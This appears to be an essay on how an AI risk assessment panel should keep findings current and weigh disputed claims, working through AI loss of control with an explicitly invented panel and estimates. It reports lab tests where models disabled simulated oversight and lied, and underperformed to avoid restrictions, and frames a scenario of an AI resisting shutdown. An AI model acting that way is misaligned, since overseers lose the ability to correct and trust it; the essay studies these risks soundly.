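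A company could try to abuse this by reporting a dozen errors in the week before a parliament votes on a law. The reports would appear on the public list, but only the examiners could mark a finding as disputed, so the company would gain little. If a complaint only expresses a different opinion about the same evidence, the examiners can say so in a sentence and pass it to whoever writes the next edition.

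### How long a finding stays useful

Findings age during review. The IPCC's 2013 report on physical science considered only papers that journals had accepted by 15 March, and its summary came out on 27 September. A six-month delay matters little for a finding about the oceans, but it can matter a lot for one about AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. After a six-month delay, the agents could handle tasks two to three times as long as those reported.

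A panel can use the doubling time to decide how often to check such a number. Let *T* be the doubling time in months, *f* the largest factor by which the panel will let the number go out of date, and *r* the months between its last look at the evidence and publication. The number then stays usable after publication for

$$T \log_2 f - r \text{ months}$$

Suppose the panel allows a factor of two. If the doubling time is four months and the review takes one month, the number stays current for three months after publication. The IPCC's shortest normal timetable gives experts six weeks, then experts and governments eight weeks, then governments another eight. Those review periods alone would take about five months, so the number would be out of date about a month before it was published.

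Annual reports are too infrequent for this kind of finding, however quickly a panel reviews them. The UN panel's next one is due in May 2027, ten months after the first. At the rates it cites, the tasks could be 2.7 to 5.7 times as long by then. The panel has promised to update its findings during the year, and the AI Safety Report published two short updates in late 2025, between its first two full editions. Morse and colleagues proposed that each of four working groups publish a report and then an update six months later. These all improve on a yearly cycle, but a panel doesn't need to recheck everything at the same pace.

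| Finding | Check it again after | Check it sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| What the best AI agents can do | Three months | A developer releases a much stronger model |
| Whether a safeguard works | Three months | Somebody gets past it |
| How many people use AI, and for what | Six months | A large developer publishes new figures |
| How AI affects employment | A year | National statistics show a sudden change |
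| How likely people are to lose control of AI this century | A year | A serious incident occurs |

The first interval follows from the arithmetic, and the rest are judgements. Long-range estimates need checking less often because one new model seldom gives much reason to change them, and asking the same experts every month would mostly pick up changes in their mood.

A panel could manage this schedule if it covered only the main findings. Ten findings checked every three months would mean 40 checks a year. If each check took two people two days, the work would take 160 working days, or most of one person's year. Many checks would leave the wording of the finding unchanged and update only its date.

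The panel should print the dates of the last and next checks on each finding. If the panel lacks the money or time for a check, it can leave the finding online with a label saying that the check is overdue. An official preparing a law will then know to call someone before quoting it.

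## One disputed AI claim taken through every step

The claim that AI systems could escape human control, with severe results, is a hard test for any assessment procedure. This section uses an invented panel of twelve people to show how the steps fit together. The panel's estimates and finding are also invented, but the research it reads is real.

### Where the AI Safety Report left the claim

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They named three conditions. A system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. They set aside a slower version, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without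 any system resisting them.

The three conditions are the best part of this treatment, because two people who disagree about the claim can find out which condition they disagree about. The account of the disagreement is less detailed. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and others don't. They cite six sources for the worried view and four for the sceptical one. As in the 2025 edition, they don't say how many experts hold each view.

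Bengio co-wrote one of the six with Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and others, and Stuart Russell co-wrote another. Hinton, Yao and Russell are senior advisers to the report. Citing them is reasonable because they are prominent holders of the view, but readers should know that these two sources come from the report's own leadership. Two of the four sources on the sceptical side are studies of sceptics' arguments. Roman Yampolskiy, who according to Field puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, co-wrote one of them. Carina Prunkl, one of the report's two lead writers, co-wrote the other. To get the sceptics' best case, a panel should also consult sceptics directly.

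### How one premise aged

Bengio and colleagues also judged that "Long-term autonomous operation is not yet feasible". They wrote that AI agents reliably failed at longer tasks and often lost track of their progress or couldn't adapt to surprises. They added that the length of tasks that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In March 2025 the figure had been about an hour. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Over the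 nine months from February to November, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.4 if it doubled every seven months, and by a factor of 5.7 if it doubled every 3.6 months.

The faster trend was already visible when the AI Safety Report came out. In a late-January update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about six and a half months over the whole period, but only 131 days, or a little over four months, for the years since 2023. The seven-month figure was a fair long-run average but a poor guide to the coming year, so a panel should print the recent rate beside the average.

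METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI can act on its own, so the 27 hours do not show that an agent can now run unattended for weeks. Most of the tasks behind METR's earlier measurements are self-contained software problems, and the human times come from people new to the work, who are slower than someone who knows the code.

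Models also do worse when a task needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models tried to design new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Even so, METR's rating of such attempts had risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Naam (2026) makes a stronger objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared projections based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's work. At 80% reliability, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. His comparison is a good reason to doubt that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do 27 hours of ordinary, messy office work. It doesn't show that METR's direct measurements are wrong, because he tested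 only projections.

Two reanalyses help the panel decide how far to trust the numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If the same holds for the new figure of 27 hours, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so equal numbers of doublings do not represent equal amounts of progress.

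A single measurement can also make people overreact. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By March, after a new model reached about 12 hours, she called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). That model's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though it comes from harder tasks.

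The panel replaces the February premise with one that specifies a date. In November 2026, the best public agents could complete about half of the well-defined software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. These tests had not shown that any agent could keep itself running for weeks while people tried to stop it.

### A claim that can be judged

"AI could escape human control" has no date or threshold, so the panel writes a narrower claim:

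> By the end of 2035, an AI system will keep running for at least 30 days after its developer and a national government have tried to stop it, without any person having told it to resist, and will cause at least 1,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

It then restates the three conditions so that they multiply together:

- Capability: by the end of 2035, a system exists that could do this if it had internet access and a copy of its own files.
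- Propensity: if such systems exist, at least one tries to keep running after people have told it to stop.
- Deployment: if one tries, it has enough access to succeed, and people fail to contain it before the damage passes the threshold.

Jackson and colleagues trace this way of splitting up a disaster to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors, which gave each step towards an accident its own probability. They warn that the method assumes engineers can list in advance how a machine might fail, which is seldom possible with AI. Three broad conditions suit AI better than a hundred detailed ones because they don't require guessing how a system would cause the disaster.

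The thresholds are arbitrary, and they exclude some alarming events. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face's systems did far less damage than the thresholds require, so it would not count, although it is evidence about propensity. The panel also leaves out systems that a person has ordered to resist. Bengio and colleagues note that somebody might give such an order out of malice or conviction. The panel would assess that danger as misuse, under a separate claim, and it says so beside the finding so that readers don't mistake its estimate for the total risk.

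### Twelve people and what they may do

The panel's organisers look for people whose interests pull in different directions, and for some with no stake at all.

| Member | Declared interest | Part in the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer | Salary and shares | Testifies |
| Developer's safety researcher | Salary and shares | Testifies |
| Nonprofit researcher | Salary from a foundation that calls AI a catastrophic threat | Testifies |
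| Machine-learning professor | $30,000 a year in free computing from a developer | Drafts capability |
| Government tester | Employed by a state institute to work on AI risk | Drafts capability |
| Safety professor | 7% of research budget from the same foundation | Drafts propensity |
| Sceptical professor | Signed a letter calling fears of extinction a distraction | Drafts propensity |
| Security specialist | None | Drafts deployment |
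| Hospital IT manager | None | Drafts deployment |
| Aviation-safety engineer | None | Chairs |
| Statistician | None | Runs the estimates |
| Forecaster | None | Checks all the drafts |

The first three people in the table are recused from writing and judging because an interested party pays their salaries. They answer questions, check the draft for factual mistakes and leave before the others discuss their conclusions. Each also gives the statistician an estimate, which the panel will print but not count. The free computing and the 7% grant fall below the limits on the panel's disclosure form, and the sceptic's letter shows a bias, which does not disqualify a member, so those three members can judge. The sceptic and the safety professor have to draft the propensity section together. This will be slow, but it prevents either from leaving out the other's best argument.

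A developer could fairly complain that its employees are excluded while the government tester is included, even though the tester's institute might lose its budget if the risk turned out to be small. The panel can't settle this complaint by argument, but it can calculate how much including the tester changes the answer.

### Sorting the evidence

The panel grades each kind of evidence from A, where people without a stake have repeated the test, to D, where no outsider can check the evidence.

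| Evidence | Condition | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| METR's earlier trend in task length, which outsiders reanalysed | Capability | B |
| METR's November results on harder tasks | Capability | C at most, until outsiders have worked through them |
| METR's review of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Capability | D |
| OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's tasks | Capability | D |
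| Laboratory tests in which models evaded oversight | Propensity | C, or A where another laboratory has repeated them |
| Company records of the Hugging Face breach | Propensity and deployment | D, unless outsiders have read them |
| How fast businesses notice and stop a misbehaving agent | Deployment | Too little to grade |

METR's review of Anthropic is awkward to grade because outsiders can't check its conclusions the way METR could check the company's records. METR isn't part of Anthropic and saw confidential material there, so it can count as an outside examiner of those records. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The panel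 gives the conclusions a D and asks Anthropic to let two panel members read the full version.

Even an unpaid outside test needs scrutiny. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and took no payment. METR wrote the first draft of the summary, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The panel notes beside the result that METR was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the summary.

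The laboratory tests bear directly on propensity, but it is easy to read too much into them. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower on tests of ability when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. These experiments show that models can behave this way when somebody sets up the conditions for it. They provide little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. The models also usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

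The panel has the least evidence about deployment. Bengio and colleagues list what matters about an AI system's surroundings, such as how critical the systems it connects to are and what it has permission to do, but the panel still needs numbers. The hospital IT manager suggests asking 50 organisations how many of their agents can open accounts or move money, and how long it took to stop the last one that went wrong. The survey would be cheap, and the panel might learn more from it than from another test of what models can do.

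### The estimates

All twelve people write down private estimates for the three conditions. After the three specialists have testified and left, the other nine discuss their reasons and estimate again. The figures below are invented and show the final estimates.

| Member | Capability | Propensity | Deployment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer | 60% | 10% | 1% | 0.06% |
| Developer's safety researcher | 80% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
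| Nonprofit researcher | 80% | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| Machine-learning professor | 50% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Government tester | 70% | 40% | 10% | 2.8% |
| Safety professor | 70% | 50% | 20% | 7% |
| Sceptical professor | 20% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Security specialist | 60% | 40% | 10% | 2.4% |
| Hospital IT manager | 40% | 30% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Aviation-safety engineer | 50% | 40% | 5% | 1% |
| Statistician | 50% | 30% | 4% | 0.6% |
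| Forecaster | 50% | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |

The nine members eligible to judge gave answers with an average of 1.6% and a median of 0.6%. The panel chose the average as its main figure before anyone answered. Leaving out any one member's answer gives an average between 1.0% and 1.8%, so no single member determines the figure.

To set performance weights, the nine also answer 15 test questions about AI whose answers will be known within a few months. Suppose the scores give the government tester 40% of the weight, the security specialist 30%, the forecaster 20% and the statistician 10%. With these weights, the final answer rises to 1.9%. But the test questions are relevant only to capability, so the panel prefers to use the weights for that condition alone. That raises the pooled estimate for capability from 51% to 61% but leaves the final answer at 1.6%, because the two most worried of the nine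 had already put capability higher than 61%.

The choice of weights therefore matters very little here. Who gets into the pool matters more.

### Removing groups of experts

The panel runs this test on all twelve people so that it covers the three whose estimates don't count towards the finding. The developer's safety researcher works for a company and on AI risk, so the panel removes the researcher in both tests.

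| Who is in the pool | People | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine who may judge | 9 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Everyone | 12 | 4.4% | 0.8% |
| Everyone without company ties | 9 | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Everyone not funded or employed to work on AI risk | 8 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Everyone with neither | 6 | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Removing the people with company ties hardly changes the average, because the engineer and the machine-learning professor gave low estimates while the safety researcher gave a high one. Removing the people who work on AI risk cuts the average to a seventh of its original value. Much of that drop comes from the nonprofit researcher's estimate of 30%. Removing only her would bring the average to 2.1%.

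People who conclude that AI is dangerous often go looking for work on the problem, so the belief may have come before the salary, and the test doesn't prove that money inflates the estimates. These people have also spent more time with the evidence than the hospital IT manager has. The panel could learn a little by asking what each of them thought before taking the job, though memory is unreliable and few will have written down an estimate. The test can still establish how much a reader's trust in this group matters.

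For some decisions, it matters very little which group a government believes. Suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of $100 billion in damage. On the lowest average in the table, it prevents about $0.3 billion of expected damage, so a government should buy it at $200 million whichever group it believes. At $2 billion, the government has to think hard about whom to trust, because the safeguard is worth buying only on the two highest averages, both of which include the nonprofit researcher.

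### Which condition divides them

The nonprofit researcher's estimate is 3,000 times the sceptical professor's. Because each estimate is a product, the gap splits neatly into the three conditions:

$$\underbrace{\frac{80}{20}}_{\text{capability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{75}{10}}_{\text{propensity}} \times \underbrace{\frac{50}{0.5}}_{\text{deployment}} = 4 \times 7.5 \times 100 = 3{,}000$$

These two disagree mostly about whether people could stop a system that was trying to escape. If they agreed about capability, their estimates would still differ by a factor of 750, compared with a factor of 30 if they agreed about deployment.

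This makes METR's November results less decisive than they first appear, because they bear on capability, where the members disagree least. Even if all nine became certain that capable systems will exist by 2035 and changed no other estimate, their average would rise only from 1.6% to 2.6%. They might change other estimates too, since a more capable system would be harder to contain. The panel should therefore ask for all three estimates again whenever the evidence on capability changes.

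The figures are invented, but Field's survey gives the pattern some support. On its five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93 on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. The two groups also differed widely on whether existing methods can produce AI that outdoes the best human scientists (3.57 and 2.40), but much less on whether advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself (3.71 and 3.35). Only about ten safety researchers answered, so these results are no more than a hint about where to look.

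### The finding

Following the IPCC's wording rules, the panel prints its members' estimates only as opinions.

> As of December 2026, evidence is limited and agreement low on whether, by the end of 2035, an AI system will escape control and cause at least 1,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage. We therefore give no probability as a finding. Our nine judging members' personal estimates run from 0.01% to 7% (average 1.6%, median 0.6%). We did not count the estimates of three specialists with conflicts of interest (0.06%, 8% and 30%). Seven of the nine members put the chance that systems capable of this will exist by then at 50% or more. Members disagree mainly about whether people would contain such a system in time, and we found little evidence on that question. One member dissents because he doubts that current methods can produce such systems. He would reconsider if an AI agent ran a small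 company unaided for a month. We will review this finding in December 2027, or within four weeks if any AI system outside a test resists shutdown for over a day.

The full claim goes directly underneath, including its 30-day period and its exclusion of human orders. The dissenter's signed note comes next, then the majority's reply.

The panel then sends the draft to developers, campaigners and governments for four weeks of comment. Suppose a developer asks the panel to delete the 30%, because newspapers will quote nothing else, and a campaign group asks it to lead with 4.4%, the average for all twelve. Both are right that the choice affects the headlines. The panel refuses both requests because it decided whose estimates would count before it had seen any. It publishes the requests with its answers. If the security specialist's counterpart at a power company sends records of how long agents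 took to shut down, the panel should delay the report and use them.

### Signs that a step went wrong

A warning sign is a reason to reopen one step, but rarely to throw out the whole assessment. The invented panel shows one of these signs, because its members disagree most about the condition with the weakest evidence.

| Step | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Defining the claim | Members find out late that they were estimating different events. Somebody proposes a new threshold after seeing the estimates. |
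| Choosing the experts | The sealed first estimates all fall close together on a question that divides the field. No sceptic helped to write the sceptics' case. |
| Dividing the roles | A specialist's testimony turns up in the draft almost word for word. The person who ran a test also leads the discussion of it. |
| Handling conflicts | All the recusals fall on one side. A journalist finds an interest that the panel never published. |
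| Admitting evidence | Ten citations lead back to one experiment. The condition that matters most depends on evidence with a D, or on none. |
| Combining estimates | The panel chose its average after seeing the results. One person's departure changes the answer several times over. |
| Wording the finding | Readers can't say what event would prove it wrong. The dissenter doesn't recognise the summary of his own view. |
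| Reviewing the draft | A sentence became softer or stronger, and no published comment explains why. |
| Updating | A number has no date. The trigger event happens and four weeks pass without a new check. |
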